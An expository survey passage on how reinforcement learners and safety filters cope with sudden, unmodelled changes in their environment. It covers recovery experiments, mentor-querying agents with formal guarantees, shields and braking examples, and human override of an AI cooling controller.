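DQN almost fully recovered when the obstacles began to move, while PPO and A2C barely recovered. When the view shifted, PPO ended with a higher success rate than before, while DQN remained far below its earlier rate. Wibowo and colleagues conclude that a test with one kind of change doesn't establish that a learner is robust to others. Their evidence supports this, although they warn that several of the differences between learners are small compared with the variation between runs.

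PPO's 90% combines recovery with ordinary training, because the agent was still improving at episode 250 and continued to improve when nothing changed. The reward results are also hard to interpret. After the change, the total penalty for a route of more than ten moves exceeds the reward for reaching the target, so some of the fall in success may be a sensible response to the new rewards.

The framework measures immediate damage by comparing the last score before a change with the first one after it. In these experiments it was never worse than −0.02, even when DQN's view was shifted and its success later fell to 17%. This is because each score averages the preceding 50 episodes, so a single failure can lower it by at most 0.02. A monitor that watched this average for sudden drops would be slow to detect a change.

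Wibowo and colleagues also give an example of two changes that hide each other. An agent starts on the left with probability 0.7, and its camera shows which side it is on. Then the probability falls to 0.3 and the camera starts mirroring its image. The agent still sees "left" 70% of the time, so a monitor that only counts observations detects no change. Unlike the harmless lava, this change affects what happens on the agent's usual route, so ordinary movement can reveal it by making the image go the wrong way.

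### Reversed motors

Some researchers avoid the long recovery by training an agent on many versions of the world, so that it has already experienced something like the change. In *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*, Benad, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) studied *actuator inversion*, an especially difficult case in which a motor command has the opposite of its usual effect. For example, a command that pushed a cart left now pushes it right. An agent can't compromise between the two versions, because the average of a left push and a right push is no push.

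They trained agents on 20 versions of each simulated task, then tested them on those versions and 40 new ones without further updates to the networks. In some tasks, such as those where only gravity and motor strength varied, one fixed policy could do well in every version. In others, mostly those with reversed or swapped motors, the agent had to work out which version it was in and act accordingly.

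*Domain randomisation* trains a single policy on all the versions without indicating which one is in use. On a scale where 1 is roughly the best achievable, it scored 0.71 on the first kind of task and 0.41 on the second. Amago, an agent whose network has a memory of recent events, scored 0.73 on both, though it had far more parameters than most of its competitors. The method that Benad and colleagues propose learns to predict the next state from the last few transitions, then uses what it has inferred about the current version to generate some of the policy's weights. It scored 0.76 and 0.80.

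These results show that an agent can adapt to fully reversed controls within an episode, without retraining, when its training has already included reversed motors. The new versions differed in how motor direction was combined with another quantity, such as leg length, which sometimes lay outside the training range. Motor direction also stayed fixed throughout each episode. For these agents, a reversed motor was one of two familiar possibilities, much as a jump in the odds was for the board-game players who had been told to expect jumps. Reversal would be an unmodelled shock to an agent that had used only normal motors, but Benad and colleagues didn't test such an agent. They acknowledge that errors in the learned model could impair adaptation if the model is misspecified or the dynamics shift quickly.

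### The Knightian blindspot

Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* that reinforcement learning's trouble with unforeseen change begins with the mathematics researchers use to state the problem. They usually describe the world as a *Markov decision process*, with a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each possible next state, and a reward. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected reward. In the standard version, the probabilities and rewards never change, so the future follows the same rules as the past.

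Maximizing expected reward accounts for risk, where probabilities are known, but not for uncertainty in Knight's sense, where they aren't. An expected reward is an average weighted by probabilities, so it can't include an event without one, and a reward function may be no useful guide in states that nobody imagined. Being able to survive such an event therefore doesn't raise a policy's score. If keeping spare abilities reduces reward even slightly, training tends to remove them. Lehman and colleagues suggest that the remaining fragility of machine learning may come from this gap in the formalism.

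They contrast reinforcement learning with biological evolution, which has produced organisms that cope with an open-ended world although no one specified the problems in advance. They propose keeping many different solutions and continuing to search for new ones without a fixed objective. Hamidi and Deacon (2025) develop the same idea in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, describing algorithms that reward novelty, let agents and environments change together, or keep every agent that meets a minimum standard instead of only the best. They also point to the immune system, which creates variety before a threat arrives by recombining stretches of DNA partly at random, and then selects what works through experience. It can therefore recognise substances that neither the individual nor any of its ancestors has met.

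Suppose that in LavaHurts a few agents in a large population had kept to the long way round while the lava was harmless. Their reward would have been about 0.97 per episode instead of 0.99, but they would have survived when the lava became deadly, whereas the agents in the lava would have died. This kind of diversity lets a population survive even though many of its members die, which is little help to the owner of one robot or the passengers in one car. A single agent could keep several policies in reserve, but it would still have to know when to switch.

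Supporters of the standard approach can reply that broad training and fast adaptation are enough. A designer can treat the rules of the world as a hidden variable and draw new ones at random for each training episode. Sudden changes then have probabilities again, so the ordinary mathematics applies. An agent trained this way learns how to find out which world it is in, as Amago did with reversed motors. The training doesn't need to include every possible shock, only enough variety for most real shocks to resemble something in it, as a collapsed bridge in many ways resembles any other closed road to a driver.

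This reply is strong for shocks that resemble a familiar change in the respects that matter. But someone still has to choose the training worlds, and may leave out the relevant kind of change. Wibowo and colleagues' results suggest that variety in one part of the interaction may not prepare an agent for changes in another. None of the 11 earlier studies they classified as illustrations had tested a change in how the agent's sensors work.

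The grid-world experiments can't settle the disagreement. PPO, DreamerV2 and WorldCloner each trained in one fixed world before the rule changed, so their slow recovery is no evidence against broad training. The agents that coped with reversed motors had already practised with them, which makes their success weak evidence about unfamiliar kinds of change. A fairer test would give a broadly trained agent and a deliberately diverse population the same amount of compute, then expose both to a change chosen by someone who had no part in designing either. It would also have to count the agents lost along the way, because the usual measures, final reward and recovery time, omit them.

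## Learners that ask a mentor before acting in unfamiliar states

An agent with a 99.9% chance of surviving each step has about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of surviving 1,000 steps and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000.

Ordinary regret guarantees allow such low odds of survival because they limit only the average loss per step. Suppose an agent's average risk of destruction per step over T steps is 1/√T, which corresponds to the √T regret of a good bandit algorithm. Over 100 steps, the average risk is 10%, and the agent has about 1 chance in 38,000 of surviving. Over 10,000 steps, the average risk falls to 1%, but the chance of survival is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. To survive 1,000 steps with 99% probability, the agent would need an average risk of about 1 in 100,000 per step.

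In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) multiply payoffs instead of adding them. Each payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, at that step, so the product is the probability of avoiding it for the whole run. They want the agent's shortfall from a reference policy to approach zero as runs get longer. This is possible even though risk can only accumulate, because the agent knows the planned length and chooses settings that make it more careful from the first step of a longer run.

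A careful agent can still make an irreversible mistake if it has no information about its actions. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell beforehand which is which. Researchers usually avoid the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake, or by telling it in advance which actions are safe. Some measure regret only from the state the agent has already reached, so an agent in Hell counts as a success because no action there is better than any other. Another solution is to give the agent a mentor who can show it what to do.

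### Giving a new state the average value

*When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that reaches a state it didn't know existed. In the paper's model, an *episodic Markov decision process with growing awareness*, the agent starts with a list of known states and estimates the future reward of each action in each one. Every episode starts in the same known state and lasts a fixed number of steps. If an action takes the agent to a state that isn't on the list, it has no estimates for choosing what to do next.

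When the agent meets a state that is not on its list, it spends the rest of its visit choosing the action with the highest average estimate across the known states. After the episode, it adds the new state to its list with the average values as initial estimates, which it then corrects through ordinary Q-learning. Because the agent can extend its list, it avoids the division of zero by zero that a Bayesian learner would face at the first encounter.

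Valuing an unknown state at the average of the known states is an optimistic choice here. Zhu and colleagues assume a "homeland condition", under which, with high probability, no unknown state is worth more than the average known one. Their learning method, a variant of UCB, needs such an upper bound on a new state's value. They show that multiplying the average by any constant below 1 can make it too low to be an upper bound.

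With S states, A actions, H steps per episode and T episodes, the regret is at most, ignoring constants and logarithms:

√(H³SAT) + H⁴SA + H²S√T

The first two terms bound the loss of the underlying algorithm when it knows every state from the start, and the third accounts for the extra loss from having to discover them. The total grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per episode tends to zero. But with 20 steps per episode, 100 states and 4 actions, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss for runs shorter than about 10 million episodes.

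The proof also assumes that every action in every state has some chance of leading to every other state. For 20 steps per episode, 10,000 episodes and 95% confidence, this chance must be at least 0.2%. The agent therefore can't get permanently stuck in any state, and it also returns to the start after each episode. Zhu and colleagues' proof thus covers learning about unforeseen states only when visiting them does no lasting harm.

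They overstate the gap when they say reinforcement learning has not addressed the problem. *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (2019) had already presented an agent that learns of unforeseen factors from an expert's advice and finds an optimal policy in a problem with about a million states. The paper contrasts this agent with one from 2016 that discovered useful actions at random in a problem with about 1,000 states.

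### Assuming the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, propose an agent that treats novelty as dangerous. It holds a large, possibly infinite, set of world models and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. At each step, it takes the most probable models, in order, until their combined probability exceeds β, the pessimism parameter (0.95, for example). It calculates each policy's expected reward under whichever of these models is worst for that policy, then follows the policy with the highest result.

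An agent that judges policies by their worst-case value explores little, so Cohen and Hutter add a mentor. Before acting, the agent randomly draws one model of the world and one of the mentor, according to their current probabilities. It calculates how well the modelled mentor would do in the modelled world. If the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, the agent lets the real mentor choose the action. It also defers to the mentor if every policy has a worst-case value of zero. Over time the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of deferring tends to zero.

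Their main safety theorem concerns events without precedent. Take any event that an action could cause and that has never happened, such as the destruction of the agent. If the set of models is rich enough, it contains a twin of the real world that is identical until the event occurs, after which all rewards are zero forever. While the event has not occurred, the twin predicts every observation as well as the truth does, so no evidence counts against it. If β is high enough to keep the twin under consideration, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent chooses something else or defers to the mentor. With w as the prior probability of the twin, the guarantee is:

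probability that the agent never causes the event first ≥ 1 − (1 − β) ÷ w

The designers don't have to describe the event, or even be able to recognise it when it happens. But if the twin has a prior probability of one in a million, a β of 0.999999 guarantees nothing, and a 99% guarantee requires a β of 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor choose every action at first, because this raises the probability of the true world and its twin before the agent takes over.

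This protection is weaker when a familiar action becomes dangerous. Suppose an agent has crossed harmless lava 5,000 times, as in LavaHurts, and the lava then becomes deadly. Those crossings have already ruled out the model in which the first step onto lava ends all reward. The agent would need to consider a model in which lava becomes deadly at that exact moment, and a prior that favours simple models gives each such model very little weight.

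Nobody can run the agent as specified. Its set of models must be enormous to plausibly include the true world, and updating a set that large is infeasible. Planning is just as hard. Cohen and Hutter give an approximate algorithm that examines every possible sequence of actions, observations and rewards up to a planning horizon. With two possible actions, two observations and two rewards at each step, a discount factor of 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps and there are more than 10⁴¹⁴ sequences. A small set of models would make the calculation possible, but it might leave out the true world, in which case the theorem would no longer apply.

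### The average and the worst case compared

Suppose a delivery robot earns 0.5 per trip along its usual corridor and has just found a side passage. It knows three places, worth 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 per trip. It assigns an 80% chance to the passage being a shortcut worth 0.6 and a 20% chance to it ending in a staircase that would destroy the robot.

Averaging the known places gives the passage a value of 0.6, so the robot takes it. If the robot can restart after a fall, taking the passage is sensible, because a fall loses one trip's reward while a shortcut adds 0.1 to every later trip. If it can't restart, the expected reward from the passage is 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48 per trip. That is slightly worse than the corridor, and the robot has a 20% chance of being destroyed.

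With β at 0.7, the pessimistic agent considers only the shortcut world and also takes the passage. With β at 0.9, it considers both worlds, gives the passage a worst-case value of zero and stays in the corridor. It still defers to the mentor on 4% of trips if it expects the mentor to use the passage and the random margin is uniform between 0 and 2 (one of the options Cohen and Hutter mention), so its first request comes after about 25 trips on average. If the mentor then takes the passage safely, the agent can rule out the staircase and use the shortcut itself.

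Pessimism is the better rule here if a fall is permanent and one of the robot's models includes the staircase. If its only model were the shortcut, the worst case would be 0.6 at every value of β, and the robot would take the passage, as the averaging agent does.

### Why limited asking can fail

Plaut and colleagues avoid world models altogether. At each step their agent receives an input describing its situation, then either acts or asks the mentor, who shows it the action to take. It never sees the payoffs, since in practice one observes only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. To transfer what it learns, it relies on an assumption they call *local generalisation*:

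added risk of using the mentor's action from a similar input ≤ L × distance between the inputs

The agent doesn't need to know the constant L. If the mentor has shown the agent how to treat a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, for example, the same treatment should be almost as safe for a 3.1 mm spot.

Even with this assumption, they prove that no algorithm works in every case. If the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps, so that the fraction of steps on which the agent asks falls toward zero, there are problems in which its probability of catastrophe approaches 1 even though the mentor is perfectly safe.

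The proof uses inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. It divides this range into equal sections, and a coin toss in each decides which of two actions is safe. The other action carries a small risk that is highest in the middle of the section and falls to zero at its edges. The mentor's answer in one section provides no information about the next, so the agent can only guess in any section where it hasn't asked.

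For example, suppose there are a million steps and 10,000 sections, and L is 1. Each wrong action then carries a risk of at most 0.005%, and 0.0025% on average. If the agent asks the mentor 1,000 times, at least 90% of the sections remain unexplored, and it guesses wrong in about half of those. The agent therefore makes roughly 450,000 wrong choices, and its chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000.

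With only 1,000 sections, the agent could ask once in each and make no further mistakes. With a million, each wrong action would carry so little risk that the agent would have at least a 60% chance of surviving even if it was wrong every time. The proof therefore uses a number of sections that grows faster than the number of questions but more slowly than the number of steps.

### When the agent can learn to stop asking

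The impossible cases require the mentor's policy to be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs to which the class can assign two actions in every possible combination. Rules of the form "brake if the obstacle is closer than some distance" have a VC dimension of 1. These rules can brake or not brake for any single obstacle, but none of them can brake for a far obstacle and not for a nearer one. In the impossible cases, the VC dimension equals the number of sections, which grows without limit.

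A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs aren't too concentrated in any small region. If an adversary can choose each input exactly, the class needs a finite *Littlestone dimension*, the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner when some policy in the class is always right. This requirement is stricter, and even simple threshold rules on a continuous scale don't meet it.

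The algorithm combines ordinary learning with a check for unfamiliar inputs:

1. The agent gives a weight to each of a finite set of candidate policies that approximates the whole class. It asks the mentor at random times and lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.
2. At each step, it uses these weights to propose an action.
3. It looks for the most similar input at which it asked and the mentor chose that same action. If the distance exceeds a threshold, it asks again. Otherwise, it carries out the proposal.

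The proof limits the total added risk by multiplying the number of mistakes by the most risk each can add. Ordinary learning limits the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits the risk from each to L times the threshold. In the improved version from the 2025 sequel, with one-dimensional inputs, a million steps and L equal to 1, the agent makes about 32 mistakes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The threshold is 0.001, so the total added risk is about 3%. Over a trillion steps, the agent makes about 1,000 mistakes, but the threshold falls to one in a million and the total added risk to 0.1%. The distance check doesn't trigger too many questions, because each answer also covers the inputs around it.

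In the delivery robot's case, this agent would ask the mentor when it first saw the passage, not 25 trips later. It only needs a way to tell that the passage is unlike anything it has asked about, even if it has no model of a staircase.

The sequel extends the result from survival to reward. Actions now affect which states come next, some changes are permanent, and the agent never restarts. Plaut and colleagues run the agent and the mentor separately from the same starting state and define regret as the mentor's total reward minus the agent's. Regret is very large if the agent ends up in a bad set of states while the mentor is in a good one. It has two parts, one from reaching worse states and one from choosing worse actions in the states reached. If "catastrophe" includes moving towards a worse set of states, the survival guarantee limits both parts. Regret and the number of questions then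 both grow more slowly than the length of the run. The agent is only guaranteed to come close to the mentor, whereas Cohen and Hutter's agent can sometimes do better.

These guarantees become very weak when the agent needs many numbers to describe its situation. The table shows the share of steps on which the agent might ask for help under the sequel's bound, again ignoring constants.

| Numbers describing each state | Run of a million steps | Run of a trillion steps |
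|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 53% | 28% |
| 100 | 93% | 87% |

The share is so high because the agent starts with no knowledge and must ask questions across the whole space. Plaut and colleagues expect that an initial set of recorded examples would reduce the share considerably. They also say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because constructing the list of candidate policies takes too much computation.

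### What the mentor and the distance measure must provide

All these guarantees depend on the mentor. An agent that does as well as its mentor has no regret, even if the mentor has only a 50% chance of surviving. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to deploy the agent where no reliably safe mentor exists. An unmodelled shock can also be new to the mentor. A driving instructor who has never seen black ice may confidently give the wrong advice, and the algorithm would not detect the error.

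Cohen and Hutter note that people may fail to recognise that a sequence of actions is leading to disaster, even if they would never have chosen it themselves. It is therefore safer for the agent to ask the mentor to choose the action than to ask for approval of its own plan.

In Plaut and colleagues' model, the mentor must also give the same answer to the same input throughout the run, which is a serious limitation after a shock. Suppose the mentor used to say that crossing the lava was safe, and the lava then becomes deadly without looking any different. The agent has already asked about an identical input, so the distance check doesn't make it ask again. Even if a random question reveals that the mentor now says to avoid the lava, the learning rule still counts the old answers. After 1,000 answers in favour of crossing, it takes about 1,000 answers against crossing for a policy of avoiding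 the lava to catch up. In a million-step run with one-dimensional inputs, the agent asks at random on about 3% of steps, so collecting those answers would take about 32,000 steps.

The mentor must also answer before the agent acts. The mathematical models assume that the answer arrives within the same step, before anything else changes. A car sliding on ice keeps moving while it waits, so it needs a conservative default to cover the delay. Delays are likely to be longest after a shock that affects many agents at once. If 1,000 agents normally ask on 1% of steps, the mentors receive an average of 10 questions per step, but a shock that makes every situation unfamiliar raises that to 1,000. This is why a city-wide blackout can overload the people who assist robotaxis.

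An agent can recognize an unfamiliar state only if its measure of distance places that state far from familiar ones. The proofs assume that this measure is perfect. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unusual inputs, and building one is still an open problem. With a poor measure, the agent may treat a newly painted corridor as unfamiliar and raise a false alarm, or treat a wet floor as the same as a dry one and miss the danger. If a doctor's rule for spots changes abruptly at 3 mm, the measure must place spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm far apart, so its designer must already know a good deal about which differences matter.

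Plaut and colleagues would also like agents to learn caution without a mentor, from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic, as a person who has had serious food poisoning may be more careful about food afterwards. Their model doesn't yet include these warning experiences, and an agent gets no such warning from a shock if its first error is fatal.

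## Safety filters around learned controllers when the dynamics change

When a car starts to slide, there is no time to consult a mentor, but an onboard program called a *safety filter* can overrule the controller almost instantly. The filter is called a *shield* when the controller is a reinforcement learner. The controller can keep learning and making mistakes, and the filter intervenes only when an action would put the system in a state from which it could not recover.

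*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) divides a filter into a monitor, a fallback policy and a rule for intervening. They work together at every step:

1. The controller proposes an action, such as keeping its speed.
2. The monitor uses a model to predict where the action would lead, and checks whether the fallback could still keep the system safe from there.
3. If the fallback could, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the filter replaces it, usually with the fallback's own action, such as braking.

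The monitor has to account for what happens after the next step. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) explains that an action can break no rule at the time and still lead to a state from which nothing can prevent disaster. For example, a car travelling towards a wall at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) cannot stop in time if it is only one metre away.

### States from which safety is always possible

A filter works by keeping the system inside a *safe set*. According to *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026), a set C qualifies if it meets two conditions:

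- C contains no forbidden state.
- For every state x in C, there is an available action u for which f(x, u) is also in C.

Here f is the model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. From any state in C, at least one action keeps the system in C, so the filter only has to reject the actions that don't. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) notes that generally no controller can keep the system within the permitted states forever from every permitted starting state, so C is usually smaller than the permitted set. For example, the last metre before the wall is permitted, but at 20 m/s it lies outside C.

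The guarantee holds however the controller chooses its actions, so it covers even a badly trained one, but it depends on the dynamics model f. The survey *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes safe sets as valid "under the assumed dynamics". Engineers can make the assumption less strict by including disturbances, such as gusts of wind up to a given strength. *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases* (2018) treats the calculation as a game, in which the safe set contains only the states from which the controller can win against every disturbance the model allows. A stronger gust can still push the system out of the safe set.

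A large safe set can be difficult to calculate. A *predictive safety filter* avoids this by searching at each step for a backup trajectory into a small set that is already known to be safe. For a car, the obvious backup is to brake to a standstill, although a robotaxi that stops in traffic can create a new danger. Filters also differ in how abruptly they intervene. Many switch to a backup controller only at the edge of the safe set. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a filter for the VISTA F-16, a research jet, that gradually blends the pilot's or AI's commands with the backup controller's.

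### Braking on unexpected ice

If reaction time is ignored, a car travelling at speed v needs this distance to stop:

braking distance = v² ÷ (2μg)

Here μ is the coefficient of friction between tyres and road, and g is gravitational acceleration, 9.81 m/s². At 20 m/s with a coefficient of 0.7, typical of a dry road, the braking distance is about 29 metres. A filter for this car can define its safe set as all combinations of speed and gap where the gap is at least the braking distance. This set meets the condition above because braking shortens the braking distance at least as fast as it uses up the gap.

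Now suppose the road is icy and the friction coefficient is only 0.2. The filter lets the controller approach a stationary lorry at 20 m/s until the gap is 29 metres, then brakes. The car needs about 102 metres to stop, so it hits the lorry at about 17 m/s. With that gap, only a speed below about 10.7 m/s would have been safe.

The learner and the constraint both failed under the same shock because both relied on a friction coefficient of 0.7. Driving straight ahead at a steady speed provides almost no information about friction, so the car's prediction errors stay small until it brakes. By then it has less than a third of the distance it needs to stop.

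A plain speed cap doesn't use a friction estimate while the car is driving. The table compares a cap of 10.7 m/s and braking from 29 metres to two filters that allow 20 m/s but assume different levels of friction.

| Constraint | Dry road (μ = 0.7) | Ice (μ = 0.2) | Slicker ice (μ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter assuming μ = 0.7, brakes at 29 m | stops in 29 m | hits at 17 m/s | hits at 19 m/s |
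| Filter assuming μ = 0.2, brakes at 102 m | stops in 29 m | stops in 102 m | hits at 14 m/s |
| Cap of 10.7 m/s, brakes at 29 m | stops in 8 m | stops in 29 m | hits at 8 m/s |

On the slicker ice, the cap would be safe only if someone had set it to about 7.6 m/s beforehand, but a cap of 10.7 m/s still limits the speed of the collision. A 10-kilometre trip takes 16 minutes at 10.7 m/s, compared with 8 at 20 m/s. The cautious filter allows 20 m/s on an empty road but has to detect obstacles 102 metres away.

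The filter can also estimate friction as it goes. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, infer hidden quantities such as friction or gravity from recent transitions and adjust the shield to match. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) let experts specify which parameters a shield should infer and how, with probabilistic guarantees. The model then allows for ice, but the car still needs data that reveal it, and would have to test its brakes briefly while the lorry was more than 102 metres away.

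### Widening the margin while the model is wrong

A filter can also become more cautious when its predictions fail, before identifying the cause. Odriozola-Olalde, Arana-Arexolaleiba and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Fear Field* on a 10 × 10 frozen lake with 16 holes. Each action initially moved a robot one square, later two squares in the same direction, and eventually one square again.

The robot learned its route by Q-learning, and a small neural network predicted where each action would take it. The ordinary shield blocked any action that the network predicted would end in a hole. After the change, the predictions were off by one square. If a hole lay two squares to the right, the network predicted a safe landing one square away, so the shield allowed the move and the robot fell in.

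Fear Field measures the distance between the predicted and actual positions, then forbids every square within that distance of a hole. In this example, the error is one square, so the predicted square beside the hole is forbidden. The outdated model still makes the wrong prediction, but the extra margin compensates for it. Meanwhile, the system collects 1,000 new samples and retrains the network. The margin disappears only after 800 steps without a prediction error.

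Odriozola-Olalde and colleagues ran 50 trials of 700 episodes each, with the first change after episode 350. The average rate of unsafe states was 0.772% for Q-learning alone, 0.0156% with the ordinary shield and 0.00179% with Fear Field. Much of the Q-learning rate comes from early training, when the unshielded robot fell constantly for about 150 episodes. Comparing the two shields is more informative about the shock, because neither let the robot fall before the lake changed. Fear Field's rate was about one-ninth of the ordinary shield's, and 60% of its trials had no falls.

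In the other trials, the retrained network was sometimes too inaccurate to prevent a fall. The margin, like other restrictions triggered by surprise, comes too late if the first error is a fall. Fear Field also slowed the robot's recovery, because it closed off the old route and the robot had to find another. In two trials, the robot never settled on a policy after the lake returned to normal. The network hadn't updated properly, so the robot kept falling and never collected the data that would have corrected the network. *Towards robust shielded reinforcement learning through adaptive constraints and exploration* (Odriozola Olalde, Zamalloa and colleagues, 2025) developed the framework further.

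The shield did not predict the double step, but its network could represent a move of two squares and learned it from 1,000 samples. The holes also stayed in place, and the shield had their positions throughout. If new holes had opened in the ice, a margin around the old holes might not have covered the new ones.

### A filter that knows about the new obstacles

A filter can keep a learner safe but leave it stuck. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, studied this problem with Dyna-Q, a version of Q-learning that also learns from simulated transitions. They trained a learner in one small grid and tested it in another. In one test, new obstacles blocked its usual path, and in the other, a gate that had been open during training stayed closed until the third step.

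Without a shield, the learner followed its old route and hit the obstacle or the gate. An ordinary shield replaced each unsafe move with a stop. At the obstacle, this kept the learner safe, but the learner kept proposing the same blocked move forever.

Jin and colleagues' shield checks whether the learner's policy stays safe over the next N steps. If it doesn't, the program makes a temporary copy of the learner's value estimates for nearby states. It updates the copy by simulating many moves in those states, with the shield correcting unsafe ones, and then uses the updated values to pick an action. This lets the learner turn away from a blocked path without retraining. The table gives the average length of each method's route as a multiple of the shortest safe one.

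| Method | New obstacles | Closed gate |
|---|---|---|
| Dyna-Q retrained in the new grid | 1.000 | 1.354 |
| Ordinary shield | stuck | 1.000 |
| Predictive shield, N = 0 | stuck | 1.073 |
| Predictive shield, N = 1 | 1.062 | 1.058 |
| Predictive shield, N = 2 | 1.046 | 1.050 |

Looking one step further ahead was enough to get round the obstacles, though each decision took 1.15 seconds, compared with 0.72 for the retrained learner. The ordinary shield scored perfectly at the gate only because it waited and the gate happened to open almost immediately. Jin and colleagues note that if the gate stayed shut until step 7 or later, the detour would be better than waiting.

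These results don't show that the shield withstands an unmodelled shock. Jin and colleagues assume that a safety controller is available and that its model contains every possible transition. In the tests, the shield had the correct constraints for the new grid, and only the learner's values and model were out of date. This would be like telling the filter in the braking example that friction had fallen to 0.2. The shield would have had no such protection on the frozen lake, where the moves themselves changed.

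Strict guarantees can greatly restrict a learner even when the kind of change is known. If an obstacle can move one square per step, it could be in any of 25 squares after three steps. That is more than half of either grid, so a shield that excludes them all leaves the learner little room to move.

### Updating a controller's model after a surprise

*Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees* (Nuchkrua and Boonto, 2026) describes a controller that uses surprise to change both its model and its safety constraint. It builds on *model predictive control*, which plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first action and then plans again. After each observation, the controller adjusts its model to make that observation more probable. It also keeps a margin from its limits that is proportional to the surprise. Some trading programs use surprise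 in market data as a similar trigger.

They simulated a system described by two numbers. The controller had to make the first follow a wave between −1 and 1 and keep the second near zero, without letting either go beyond ±3. At step 300, the dynamics suddenly changed. For example, the effect of the second number on the first tripled, from 0.08 to 0.24 per step. Nuchkrua and Boonto compared three controllers:

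- **Nominal predictive control** kept its old model and a persistent tracking error.
- **Robust predictive control** also kept its old model but planned with a fixed safety margin. It stayed within the limits and remained cautious.
- **The surprise-driven controller** had a brief rise in error, then recovered its tracking while staying within the limits.

The paper presents this comparison only in graphs, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge. In further tests with gradual drift in the sensors or dynamics, removing either the adjustable margin or the cap on model changes led to worse tracking or broken limits.

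Nuchkrua and Boonto write that a large surprise speeds up learning, but their proof that the model can't change too much at once assumes a step size of at most a constant divided by (1 + surprise). A surprise of 9 would reduce the maximum step size to a tenth of that constant. The recovery may therefore come more from ordinary error correction, in which a bigger error already produces a bigger adjustment.

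The change at step 300 came without notice, but it was inside the model class because it changed only the values in the controller's table of coefficients for the dynamics. The controller also had room for its first errors, since the system was stable before and after the shock and the limits were three times as wide as the wave. The safety proof assumes that prediction errors stay within a bound while the model adapts. On the icy road, the corresponding error would be the missing 73 metres of braking distance, which leaves no room to adapt.

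### Learning a shield from catastrophes

When nobody can specify the dangers in advance, a shield can record them as they happen. In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022) added a table of catastrophic mistakes to PPO, the learner that struggled when the door keys changed. Each entry pairs a state with an action, and the agent may never take that action in that state again. Because an entry is added only after the agent makes the mistake, the shield can prevent only repeats.

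Shperberg and colleagues tested this system, ShieldPPO, on a grid where about 94% of episodes had no lava. Each of the others had lava in one of some 2 × 10²⁵ possible arrangements. The agent couldn't see the lava, only a signal indicating the arrangement. The researchers grouped the rarest arrangements under a single signal. Reaching the goal earned 10 points, while stepping into lava lost 1,000 and ended the episode.

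ShieldPPO was the only learner to settle on the best policy. Ordinary PPO mostly learned to stay where it was, probably because it kept repeating serious mistakes. A risk-averse method made fewer mistakes than ShieldPPO, but only because it almost never moved. When ten agents shared one table, they reached the best policy about ten times faster than agents with separate tables. All ten could avoid a mistake after one of them had made it, as cars in a fleet could.

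This shield doesn't predict unfamiliar dangers, so it gives no protection against a new arrangement of lava until an agent steps in. It also depends on three assumptions that Shperberg and colleagues acknowledge are strong: the world consists of separate states, the list of mistakes fits in memory, and someone tells the agent which action caused the catastrophe. On the icy road, that action was keeping up speed more than 100 metres before the lorry, rather than braking just before impact. An exact record of the car's speed and position would probably never match again, while a broader rule against driving at 20 m/s would also apply on dry roads. An entry also stays on the list after the danger disappears, just as the grid-world agent kept avoiding lava that had become harmless.

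### Limits around a cooling controller

In 2018, Google combined several of these constraints when it let an AI system developed with DeepMind, its AI laboratory, directly control the cooling in several data centres. An earlier version only made recommendations to the operators, which cut those cooling systems' energy use by around 40%, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018).

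*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a cooling control system that took readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predicted how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature. The system discarded low-confidence actions and checked the best remaining ones against limits set by the operators. The data centre's local control system then checked the instructions against its own limits.

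If the AI broke a safety constraint, control passed automatically to a neutral state. Operators could also end AI control at any time and return to the plant's usual rules, with a smooth handover to avoid sudden changes in the equipment. The local checks and the rules could still work if the neural networks were wrong, but they could also respond wrongly to a failed pump or faulty sensor that the people who wrote them hadn't considered.

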